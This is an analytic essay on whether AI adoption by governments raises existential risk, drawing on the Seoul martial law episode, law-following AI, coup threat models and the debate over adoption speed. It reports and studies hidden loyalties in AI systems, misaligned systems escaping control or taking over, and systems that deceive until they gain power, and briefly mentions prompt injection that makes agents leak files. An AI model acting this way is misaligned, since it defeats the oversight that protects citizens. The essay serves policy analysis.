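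That answers the point about collusion well, but the point about ownership less well. People who own AI systems would have an income and legal rights over them. Mowshowitz predicts that many owners will let their systems run by themselves because it pays better, but he may be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners can lose influence, but not that they lose their livelihoods.

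A more hopeful objection is that AI could represent people. Each citizen might have a loyal system that read new laws and objected to any that would harm its user. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list such "AI delegates" as an idea worth developing. Mowshowitz is pessimistic even if everyone has a highly capable system that obeys only its user, because governments and companies would have more powerful ones. To keep up, people would have to let their systems act without consulting them.

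Delegates would help people understand what the state was doing, but people would also have lost some of their bargaining power. A union negotiator gets results because the members can stop work, and a lawyer because a court can make the other side comply. If the state did not need someone's work or taxes, their delegate would have only their vote and legal rights to bargain with. Delegates would therefore be most useful while elections and courts still constrained the government.

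Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion of the slow argument but doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to stop working or rebel. This seems right, since pensioners and people who pay almost no income tax vote on the same terms as everyone else, and governments court their votes. If he is correct, who staffs the police, the army and the courts matters more than where the government gets its money.

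80,000 Hours lists other reasons to worry less. Well-aligned AI might help people solve the problem. Losing control might also not be a catastrophe, because a society in which benevolent AI systems held power could be a good one. Mowshowitz thinks that asking an aligned AI for a solution could work as a fallback, as long as nobody takes an irreversible step first. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can train new ones in a few years, but a country that has replaced its army with autonomous weapons may find it much harder to go back, because the people who want to would have no armed force to back them.

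### The fast version

A coup could end people's influence over the state suddenly instead of gradually. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three things that would make one easier. The first is AI that is loyal to the head of an institution rather than to the institution or the law. A president or general with such a workforce would not have to persuade anybody to cooperate. The second is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve the public but secretly serves someone else, perhaps an insider at the company that trained it. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have AI capabilities that nobody else can match or defend against.

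Government adoption contributes most directly to the first, because most agencies would by default buy a system that takes orders from the top. It may also contribute to the third. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), a recent executive order gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This is a step toward a monopoly, though still far from one.

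In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2025) explained why loyal AI would matter even without a coup. They were responding to press reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, ultimately wanted to replace federal staff with machines. A new president's orders often have no real effect until civil servants change what they do. Civil servants are numerous and usually outlast presidents, which slows change down. Firing and replacing tens of thousands of them is a huge undertaking, but a leader could very quickly swap one AI system for another or change its instructions. A single change to a prompt could redirect a welfare programme from one group to another.

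They admit that this could be good, because a newly elected government could quickly do what its voters wanted. Civil servants can delay a popular reform as easily as an abuse of power. The case for keeping them is therefore strongest when they resist unlawful orders, and weaker when they resist policies they merely dislike.

### What human staff did in Seoul

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution allows the Assembly to demand an end to martial law, so the outcome depended on whether its members could meet and vote before soldiers stopped them.

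The military helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's permission to cross Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, recounts that he refused three times, including once at 22:46, because the callers would not say clearly what the flights were for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, 73 minutes after the declaration. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out, but he told his troops to wait and not to cross the bridge to the Assembly's island.

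Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces, did send troops to parliament. Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reported that he said three days later he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out because he judged it clearly illegal. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, credits the delay in mobilising the military with giving lawmakers time. Enough of them got through the blockade to hold a vote, and they unanimously revoked martial law, which ended six hours after it began.

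The commanders' accounts should be read with some caution, since they had an interest in saying they had refused. The Korea Times (2024) reported that prosecutors still believed Kwak had played an important role in the alleged insurrection. According to The Korea Times (2025), Kwak later testified that the president himself had given him the order by telephone, while the former defence minister denied the accusation.

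Others did not refuse. When the Constitutional Court removed the national police chief from office, it found that he had carried out Yoon's orders even though he clearly knew they were unlawful, Newsday reported. The Star's *How South Korea's brief martial law upended lives* (2025) identifies only one civil servant who resigned during the martial law. The human check was patchy, and it worked because a few people in the right places caused delay and many others did as little as they could. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* describes soldiers and police who carried out illegal orders half-heartedly. It contrasts this with 1952, when a president ignored a similar resolution of the Assembly. The legal safeguard existed both times, but in 2024 the people who had to enforce the president's orders were unwilling to do enough to override the safeguard.

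An AI system would not necessarily have been more obedient than Colonel Kim, who asked a routine question and got no answer. Software that required a stated purpose for every flight would also have turned the helicopters away. But someone could have entered a false purpose, or a superior could have removed the requirement, and the software would have had no basis for flagging the flights.

### When a coup would be permanent

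Most coups are not existential catastrophes, because the regimes they create eventually fall. South Korea's military dictatorship, for example, ended in 1987. Regimes fall because rulers die, armies split, and an economy that needs educated workers gives those workers some power. AI could make all three less likely to end a regime. An automated army might not split, an automated economy would not need the workers' cooperation, and AI systems could keep following a ruler's instructions after he dies.

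That could make a coup permanent in one country, which would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. A coup in a small state that rents its AI from a foreign company would probably not spread, because the company could cut off the service and other countries could help the opposition. The danger would be much greater if the coup happened in a state with the most advanced AI and weapons, which might be able to subdue its rivals, or if similar coups succeeded in several great powers. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters who relied on AI would have few people left to check it, so any misaligned system they used would face fewer obstacles.

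### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If the problem is that AI would obey orders people might refuse, one solution is to build AI that refuses them too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to commit a crime or violate the constitution, whoever gave the order. They have in mind agents more capable than those available when they wrote, able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

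They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who likewise sees the law only as a list of penalties for misconduct. A human official who thinks this way still has to worry about prison, but an AI henchman does not, so it has one less reason to obey the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. He is rude to a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. In some American states the prisoner cannot sue the state, but he can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, that law does not apply, because it covers only "persons". The medical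 staff are not liable either, since the forged note deceived them, so the prisoner has nobody to sue.

Lawmakers could close this gap by making the state pay for harm its AI systems cause. But O'Keefe and colleagues do not want to rely on punishment after the fact, which is especially weak in government because officials and agencies are often immune from lawsuits. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to bar agents from certain government jobs unless they demonstrably follow the law. Placing duties on an agent need not mean giving it rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), who critically evaluates the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this separation the proposal's central innovation. Courts could also cancel regulations issued by AI henchmen, much as they already set aside unlawful agency decisions.

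A law-following agent might be a stronger check than people are, but copies of one model would make the same mistakes, as in the example of the fraudulent firm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plot needs the obedience of n officers and each has probability r of refusing, independently of the others. The plotters get everyone's obedience with probability

P(all obey) = (1 − r)ⁿ.

If a plot needs ten officers to comply and each has a one-in-five chance of refusing, it has about an 11% chance of success. If one AI model holds all ten posts, its copies decide alike, and it has the same chance of refusing, the plot's chance of success rises to 80%. The model would have to refuse about 89% of the time to match the officers. It might do much better, since a well-designed model could refuse almost every plainly illegal order. The 11% figure also assumes that officers decide independently,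 when in reality they watch what others do.

### Who decides what is lawful

An AI agent has to know that an order is unlawful before it can refuse it on those grounds. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways it could decide, without claiming to settle the question. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a conclusion that no lawyer would accept and then act on it across the whole government. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which keeps the final word with human judges. In making that prediction, it would have to ignore improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or getting a presidential pardon. Prediction also would not help with the many rules that bind a government but are unlikely to reach a court.

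The hardest case is a head of government who disagrees with AI agents about what the law means. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through lawyers at the Justice Department. If AI agents had to accept those interpretations, they could not check a lawless president. If they could reject them, a law requiring such agents might interfere with the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. They also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country. One remedy they suggest is to send such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

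South Korea shows how much depends on the answer. Its Constitutional Court held that sending armed soldiers to parliament to prevent the vote had violated the political neutrality of the armed forces, Courthouse News reported, but the court ruled four months later. On the night itself, an agent that deferred to the president would have obeyed the order to drag out lawmakers. An agent that tried to predict the court's ruling would probably have refused, because Kwak says he saw at once that the order was illegal.

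A law-following agent might still have approved the helicopters, because a request to fly across Seoul is not unlawful in itself, and plotters could divide an illegal operation into many steps that each look harmless. The agent would need to ask what an order was for and wait for a good answer, as Colonel Kim did. It would also need to know enough about the wider situation to recognize a false answer.

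Even a perfect agent of this kind would enforce a bad law as faithfully as a good one, so a government that controlled parliament could change the law first and then give its orders. It would also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a government can replace its staff with AI and stop listening to citizens without breaking any law. And somebody in the government may be able to replace or retrain the agent. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for verifying that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before they get government power. This verification would protect the public only if the people doing it did not answer to the leader whose orders the agents might have to refuse, and if they repeated it after every change to the model.

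Legal scholars have only begun to study these questions. More than forty people from law, computer science and related fields discussed them at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not try to report a consensus.

### Records, audits and shared authority

Forethought, a research organisation that also published the work on coups, considers AI in the hands of a government about as important a risk as misalignment. Its 2026 proposals include safeguards beyond the model itself. Agencies would have to keep full logs of their AI use, and the law would treat those logs as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious behaviour to a body outside the executive, such as a special court or a congressional committee. Congress's auditors would get more capacity to examine AI in national security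 work, and whistleblowers in secret agencies would be free to speak to Congress.

These measures could make some abuses easier to find. Forethought points out that AI systems create records as they work, and many write out their reasoning, whereas an official can give an illegal order aloud and leave no record. But outsiders may currently see none of the AI systems' records. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so the company that built a system cannot tell what an agency does with it. Logs also wouldn't help much if the people under investigation controlled them.

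Audits also take time. They could reveal that an agency had spent a year monitoring opposition politicians, but the events in Seoul were over in six hours. Preventing a fast seizure of power requires limits that are already in place when someone gives the order. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise their use, capping the force any one person can command, and building in geographical limits so that a government could not easily turn the weapons on its own citizens. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs these weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

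Forethought also wants developers to write rules for how their models should behave in government, including a ban on helping to overthrow civilian rule. The rules would have to cover many borderline cases without making the model refuse ordinary work. Forethought sees the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year as an opportunity to pass new laws, partly because the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has already drawn lawmakers' attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance.

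Shared authority deliberately brings back some of the delay that human staff now cause, but it also delays legitimate orders. O'Keefe and colleagues say that perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal is that it could stop a government from adopting AI fast enough. Forethought also accepts that some of its rules may slow adoption, and it favours those that add real protection with few drawbacks, because a democracy also has to survive competition from abroad.

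## The case that a government without AI is in greater danger

Some people who take existential risk seriously want governments to use more AI soon. They accept that AI systems in government can go wrong, but they think a government without them would be too slow to deal with the AI that everyone else is using. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) makes this case for the US federal government, mainly its civilian agencies. It defines adoption broadly, from an official using a chatbot to an agency automating a whole process.

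The essay gives three reasons for the government to adopt AI quickly: it will need AI to respond to existential threats, elected institutions will need it to keep up with companies, and a government that waits may end up adopting it in a panic. The essay expected agencies to fall further behind business because they have few technical staff, old computer systems, slow purchasing rules and little reward for trying anything new. If AI progress speeds up, an agency that stays two years behind will also miss more each year. The Trump administration has since pushed agencies harder to adopt AI, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes, but the argument about whether they should adopt it is the same.

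### A state that cannot keep up

Suppose a law requires developers to test their AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Officials then have to read the test reports, repeat some of the tests and notice what a company has left out. If a few dozen officials do this by hand while developers use AI to produce new models and thousands of pages of paperwork, the law will have little effect. Forethought argues that officials will need AI tools to check that advanced models are safe, audit systems without exposing private data, stop cyberattacks and supervise AI agents. For example, the agency that enforces export controls could monitor compliance automatically, and the cybersecurity agency could search government networks for weaknesses continuously.

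The essay names four catastrophes that a government might fail to prevent if it could not keep up: devastating pandemics, war between great powers, a breakdown of social and economic institutions, and the disempowerment of humanity by advanced AI. The link to the last is fairly direct, because if the government cannot write and enforce sensible rules, AI companies will regulate themselves, and one of them is more likely to release a model that nobody can control. The essay's notes compare this with the 2008 financial crisis, which they attribute partly to a financial sector that had grown more complex than its regulators understood.

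The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes how such a failure might unfold. In its scenario, AI makes it cheap to file lawsuits and complicate tax returns, so the courts have to ration their attention and the tax authority audits fewer and fewer people. New medicines pile up at the drug regulator, and patients turn to grey markets. Companies take over food and workplace inspections, and richer neighbourhoods buy their own security. By 2045, the United States is a patchwork of private cities. Engineers in one of them have finished training a model far more powerful than any before it. They know the danger but want to switch it on anyway, and no public authority is left to stop them.

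This forecast assigns dates to events over two decades, so it is bound to be wrong in many places, and for most of its length it assumes that large models turn out to be easy to control. It is useful mainly for its account of how a weak state could matter to existential risk. Nothing that happens before the last scene is existential in itself, but people lose the institutions they would need when a truly dangerous system arrives.

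The danger that a government without AI becomes too weak to govern is the opposite of the danger that a state run by AI stops needing its people. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats both as parts of the same problem. It borrows from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI at least as capable as people at all decision-making tasks, could push a country out of this corridor in either direction. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AGI to watch and control people, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its authority to companies and other groups with better AI.

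People who share this picture can still disagree about which danger is closer. In an online discussion of the Forethought essay, a critic pointed out that governments often work against their own people, so making them more effective is not purely good. The essay's author, speaking for herself and not for Forethought, agreed and said this worried her, but she thought the likely alternative, almost no effective governance of AI in the United States, was worse. Her judgement is about one country at one time and would be hard to extend to a state that already jails its critics.

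The critic also doubted that the government's own use of AI would matter by the time AI was powerful enough to threaten humanity. The author replied that the important work comes earlier. She expects AI to make the world fast and confusing well before anyone builds a system far beyond human abilities, and the tools available then to help officials cope. Neither could prove the other wrong, because they were picturing different futures. If AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within months, there will be little time for better government tools to help, but they could make a large difference if it takes ten years.

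### Whether AI would supply the missing capacity

An agency can buy AI without becoming more capable. Bullock and colleagues mention a field evaluation of a fraud-detection system in a tax department. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still acted against them slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up on the model's warnings.

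People whose main interest is effective government share this worry. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, complains that official guidance dwells on what could go wrong with AI and rarely mentions the risk that public agencies fall further behind private companies. It thinks AI will have to be part of rebuilding state capacity. But in *AI in government*, written for the same think tank, Lewis (2026) identifies the main obstacles as rigid hierarchies, isolated departments and excessive caution, and warns that without reform, AI may amplify agencies' existing inefficiencies.

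The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, would do much of the work in the Forethought argument, but it is short of staff and money. According to the America First Policy Institute's March 2026 policy brief, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees and has received $30 million in total since it was founded. The equivalent British institute has received more than $330 million. CAISI could use better software, but Congress could help it more quickly by giving it money and staff.

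In its essay, Forethought recommends that agencies hire technical experts, pay them better, replace old computer systems and put their data in order. It expects these steps to make adoption both faster and safer. Someone who wanted no AI system to decide anything in government could still support almost all of them. State capacity is therefore a much stronger argument for building up the agencies that deal with AI than for handing decisions to AI across the state.

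The critic also doubted that a lack of capacity is what holds back regulation. He thought officials already knew how to write good laws but were unwilling to pass them. His example was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he considered competently written and that the governor vetoed in 2024. The author answered that a government needs both willingness and competence, that it was not on track to be competent, and that nobody could be sure how willing it would become. Elsewhere in the discussion, she wrote that much AI policy assumes a government that can both require testing and tell when a company is ignoring the requirement.

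Another participant suggested that a more competent government could make people more willing to regulate AI, because they often oppose regulation on the ground that the government ruins what it regulates. A further reply called this very roundabout, since the whole government would have to improve and the public would then have to notice. On this point the two sides mostly disagreed about timing, since a law needs willingness to pass and competence to work afterwards. CAISI's budget gives the critic some support, because when an office is weak for lack of money, part of the cause is a lack of political will.

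### Companies that outgrow their overseers

Forethought's argument about democracy starts from the advantages AI gives to whoever uses it well. Companies that adopt it early may make enormous profits and turn them into political influence, or use AI to lobby directly. Legislators who still read bills and letters without AI would find that pressure hard to resist. Power could also shift inside the government. If one department uses AI far better than the others, it can take on more work and will gradually gain responsibilities without anybody planning it. The essay noted that the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts at the time.

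Companies that sell AI to the government have a further advantage, because the officials who buy it often don't know the product well. An agency without its own experts cannot easily tell whether a system is any good, whether a rival's would be better, or whether somebody has shaped it to favour a particular agenda. The essay gives Microsoft as an example of a powerful supplier, and puts its share of the government's office software at around 85%. Hackers, including some working for the Chinese government, have repeatedly broken into Microsoft's systems, but agencies have found it very difficult to switch suppliers.

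The example can also be used against the essay, because if agencies cannot leave a supplier of word processors, they may find it at least as hard to leave a supplier of AI that handles their casework. The critic made this point and argued that it matters for existential risk, since a government that depends on AI will be reluctant to hurt itself by restricting AI.

Suppose a tax agency uses an AI model to process refunds, and researchers then find signs that the model is misaligned. A legislator proposes suspending all models of that kind until their developers can show that they are safe. The agency lobbies against the bill, warning that refunds would stop for four months. Its concern is honest, and its opposition means that companies don't need to lobby against the bill themselves.

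The author said she worried about this too, but argued that without AI in government, the regulation of AI would be ineffective or would fall to private companies anyway. She also thought companies' influence would be much worse if the government had no expertise of its own or bought from only one supplier. Another participant doubted that dependence mattered much, since the government uses a great deal of software and does little to promote the software industry. The critic replied that if Microsoft Office turned out to be dangerous, a government whose procedures all relied on it would surely be less likely to ban it. The participant said this was becoming a distant hypothetical. He expected a government that used Office to understand its benefits and faults better, and he thought most AI systems the government used would be fairly harmless.

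However, officials can understand a product's faults and still be unwilling to ban it. Even if the alternative would be worse, as the author argues, dependence on AI could still weaken the will to regulate it. Her reply does show that how agencies adopt AI matters. An agency that can switch between three suppliers, and still has staff who can do the work by hand, has less to lose from a strict law. Forethought recommends similar measures, including backup systems and qualified staff who can step in when automation fails. It also wants ways to separate the interests of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. These measures cost money every year and bring no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so they are easy to cut.

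A government might get some of the benefits of AI without depending on it. One participant suggested that donors could pay for a think tank that used AI to work out good plans for the government, and officials would be free to ignore them. The participant also pointed out that private contractors adopt new tools faster than agencies. The author liked the idea of more work like this, but was uneasy about contractors holding nearly all of a government's AI capacity. Such a think tank would give officials better advice without giving any AI system authority, but it would have trouble seeing the confidential information on which many decisions depend.

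### Gradual or rushed adoption

The third argument is based on the assumption that the government will eventually adopt AI, whatever anyone recommends. If it starts now, it can train its staff, test systems on a small scale, correct mistakes and use the time it saves to manage the next step. If it waits, pressure to adopt AI builds until a crisis forces the change, and agencies then buy whatever is available without testing it. The essay adds that later adoption would be riskier even without a crisis, because AI systems will be more capable and act more independently, there may be fewer companies to buy from, and the world may be less stable.

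Two of the critic's objections were misunderstandings, which the author cleared up. He found it strange that a conspicuous failure would make agencies rush to install the technology that had just failed. She had meant failures of the old way of working. If foreign hackers embarrassed the government by breaking into its ageing systems, or terrorists succeeded because an agency reacted too slowly, the president might demand immediate modernisation. He also objected that companies cannot have more bargaining power than a government, which makes the laws. She had been thinking of the government as a customer, which gets worse terms when there are only one or two sellers.

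His main complaint was that the essay supports its claim that gradual adoption is much safer only with speculation. She replied that she was more confident of this point than of most others, but did not argue for it further. The third argument depends on this claim, and their exchange produced no evidence for it.

Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) judges that the Department of Government Efficiency's hurried programme may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI, despite orders from the top. Presenting AI as a way to save money and cut jobs did little to change how agencies work and made a difficult environment worse. This supports the view that haste is a poor way to adopt AI, but it is much weaker evidence that haste is dangerous, because an agency whose project stalls has not given an AI system any power.

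In a similar case from the essay's notes, DOGE wanted a tool to help it navigate the main portal of the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. According to a Wired report cited in the notes, the project would have taken several years because someone would first have had to map every database and describe every column by hand. A government in a panic might face the same obstacle and adopt very little AI. More dangerously, it might skip the mapping and give an agent access to everything.

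Waiting may also be safer, because a government that adopts late learns from other people's accidents and researchers have more time to find ways of checking a model's goals. One participant expected the government to buy mostly systems that were a few years old and that companies had tested thoroughly through use. Whether early adoption is safer depends on whether AI systems' ability to do harm improves faster than people's ability to check and contain them, and on whether starting early prevents a later rush. Forethought concedes that steady adoption could get officials used to the risks, or make them want more automation than they can safely handle.

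Because adoption may well stay slow, the essay recommends that people outside the government prepare for two bad outcomes. The first is a collapse of state capacity, which would leave the federal government too weak to deal with AI. Independent auditors, state governments or institutions in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands might then have to do part of its work, and safety researchers would do better to work directly with AI companies. The second is a late rush to adopt AI. To prepare for that, the essay suggests having teams of experts who could join agencies at short notice, along with tested tools and simple instructions for installing AI as safely as circumstances allow.

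A reader of the essay doubted that outside preparation would help much in a rush. Agencies are slow because several layers of officials have to approve a new system, buy it and train staff to use it, and a plan written by outsiders would face the same delays. The proposed experts may be more useful than the plan, since an official who has to decide within a week can at least call someone who understands the system.

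### What adoption could make worse

Forethought gives its own list of dangers, which overlaps a good deal with the fears of people who oppose adoption:

- **Subversion.** People who control the government's AI systems could change what those systems do, perhaps in ways that are hard to undo, or use them to reach confidential data. Growing reliance on AI could also weaken the government's oversight of AI companies.
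- **Unsafe deployment.** An agency might accept an unreliable system because it is fast. Automated military systems could escalate a conflict, several systems could interact in ways nobody foresaw, or a system could escape human control.
- **Faster races.** Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Government demand could also attract investment to AI development and leave less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems.

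The essay says that care can reduce these risks but not eliminate them. It excludes from its scope the danger that a government might install AI safely and then use it to keep very harmful decisions in place. The omission is important because that danger is the main concern of people who worry about AI-enabled coups.

For the risks it does cover, the essay recommends a few strong safeguards over many weak ones. It argues that agencies will drop burdensome rules in a crisis, when they need them most, so a good safeguard is easy to follow, works for more advanced AI as well, and stays in place during an emergency. An automatic check that runs whenever a system acts meets this standard better than a form an official has to fill in. But a rule that slows an agency down may be working as intended, especially if it prevents a system from acting on thousands of cases before anyone has looked at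 the first.

The critic thought the essay underrated how much government contracts speed up AI development, since they add to AI companies' revenue, which the companies can spend on building more powerful models sooner. The author replied that the effect is small because private customers and investors matter far more. According to the essay's notes, federal agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts by August 2023, to be paid over several years. That figure is old, and she offered no estimate of the effect, but her answer is reasonable for an agency that buys a few thousand chatbot accounts. It does not address races between countries, where a rival government that sees an American agency or army become more effective will respond even if the contract was small.

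### The argument from national competition

The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, argues that the federal government needs to adopt AI to keep up with private companies and foreign adversaries. It warns that falling behind would damage national security and public trust. It wants agencies to become more efficient and, in defence, more "lethal".

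Much of its brief describes obstacles to adopting AI. Pay for most federal staff is capped at $195,200 a year, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. The Pentagon must budget separately for research, procurement and maintenance, which software companies do all at once, and this separation delays or even stops purchases. Secret work needs secure computers, which are scarce. In 2025, the military command responsible for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced AI chips for its classified network, and its chief data officer said he knew of nobody in the department with as much capacity on such a network. Commercial data centres at the time had tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

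The brief also argues that the government needs people who can anticipate developments in AI. In its view, a small team that followed the growth of AI models could have predicted years ago that data centres would run short of electricity. It therefore recommends that Congress give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year and have it report quarterly on the state of international competition. This proposal should appeal to people who fear losing control of AI, since the same analysts could warn of dangerous capabilities.

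Clear security guidance would make AI agents safer and help government agencies adopt them. Attackers can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent that reads them may run unauthorised programs or send out confidential files. Some agencies have delayed or abandoned plans to use agents because they have no guidance on how to do so securely. The America First Policy Institute asks the federal standards agency for guidance with stricter protections for intelligence and defence than for routine office work. Agencies could then go ahead with low-stakes uses and would have a written standard to meet for the riskier ones.

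But Forethought counts a race as a danger of adopting AI, and the America First Policy Institute wants to win one. It wants CAISI, a small office, both to test American companies' models for threats to national security and to help those companies win the AI race, partly by passing on their requests for deregulation. An official who has spent a year helping a company may be slow to report that its new model is unsafe.

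The brief also does not explain how falling behind a rival would create an existential risk. Falling behind is a serious loss for a country, but it threatens humanity's future only if the winner could make its dominance permanent or if the race itself leads to a disaster. The possibility of permanent dominance is a reason for democracies to adopt AI quickly, but the possibility of a disastrous race is a reason for both sides to slow down, which is harder once one of them adopts AI. Competition is a better argument for defending government networks against AI-assisted hackers than for giving AI systems control of weapons, because no rival could reasonably see network defense as a threat.

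### How much better oversight would have to be

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to settle. All the numbers in it are invented. Let u be the chance that a misaligned system goes undetected, and t the chance that it then takes over. The risk of a takeover is

R = u × t.

Suppose that without AI in government, u is 10% and t is 5%. The risk is then 0.5%. Government posts bring access and authority, so suppose that adoption raises t to 15%. If detection stays as it was, the risk triples to 1.5%. Adoption lowers the risk only if it improves detection enough that

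u × 15% < 0.5%, or u < 3.3%.

Officials with AI tools would have to catch at least two-thirds of the misaligned systems they would otherwise miss. In general, if adoption multiplies the chance of a takeover by some factor, it has to divide the chance of missing a misaligned system by more than that factor.

The result depends heavily on what the government delegates. If agencies used AI only for drafting and search, t might rise from 5% to 5.5%. Adoption would then reduce the risk if u fell below about 9.1%, so even a modest improvement in oversight would justify adoption. If a government gave AI systems command over other agencies and t rose to 50%, adoption would reduce the risk only if u fell below 1%.

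The fear of a late rush changes the comparison, because a government that waits may not stay without AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that waiting ends in a rush, and that t would then be 25%, with u still at 10%. Waiting now carries a risk of

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 2.5% = 1.5%,

which is the same as the risk of steady adoption with no improvement in detection at all. Any improvement would make steady adoption the safer choice. This is why it matters so much that nobody has shown how likely a rush is, or how much more dangerous it would be. If steady adoption can also end in a rush, as Forethought admits it might, part of the advantage disappears again.

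Advocates of adoption expect u to fall a lot and t to rise only a little. Critics expect u to fall only a little and t to rise a lot, because they think officials lack the will to use better oversight and dependence will make AI systems harder to remove. Nobody has measured either effect. The formula also covers only a takeover by misaligned AI. It omits the possibility that better tools could help a government prevent a pandemic or a war, and that obedient AI might let a government stay in power indefinitely.

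The two effects are hardest to separate in the agencies that Forethought most wants to equip, including those that test AI models, defend government networks and enforce export controls. Better tools there would reduce u the most, but a misaligned model overseeing other AI would also do the most harm. An agency could get some of the benefit at less risk by leaving the decision to approve a model to an official who has time to read the test results.

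## The case that government use adds little to existential risk

Two groups doubt that using AI in government adds much to existential risk, for opposite reasons. Some think an AI takeover is too speculative to guide policy, so they see ordinary injustice as the main danger of AI in government. Others think a takeover is likely but expect it to start at an AI developer, regardless of how governments use AI.

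### AI as an ordinary technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. They expect AI to become far more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can stop very capable systems from acquiring much power.

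Narayanan and Kapoor argue in part that new technology spreads slowly. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to be especially long where mistakes have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical techniques.

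Complex models are hard to test, which is one reason for the delay. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already diagnosed. A child protection agency could make the same mistake if its model's inputs included whether a social worker had already opened a file.

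Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has worked reliably in less important jobs. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with more important work. This directly challenges the premise that a misaligned system could use a government post, since such a system would rarely get one.

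A system that behaved well until it had power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important but solvable engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and better AI makes deception easier to detect. They rely mainly on controls outside the model, such as audits, narrow permissions, automatic cut-offs and procedures that make actions reversible. They have little faith in a human in the loop, who tends to approve whatever the system proposes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

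Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that further research could show the risk to be zero. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think no amount of observation would settle the risk of nuclear war in this way. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan is more dismissive. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" and put it on a par with aliens landing tomorrow.

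The asteroid comparison does not address what people should do while they wait for better measurements. Waiting did little harm in that case, because observing an asteroid does not bring it closer. If governments hand over work to AI during the research and dismiss the staff who used to do it, they may find it harder to act on the results.

### Resilience instead of restriction

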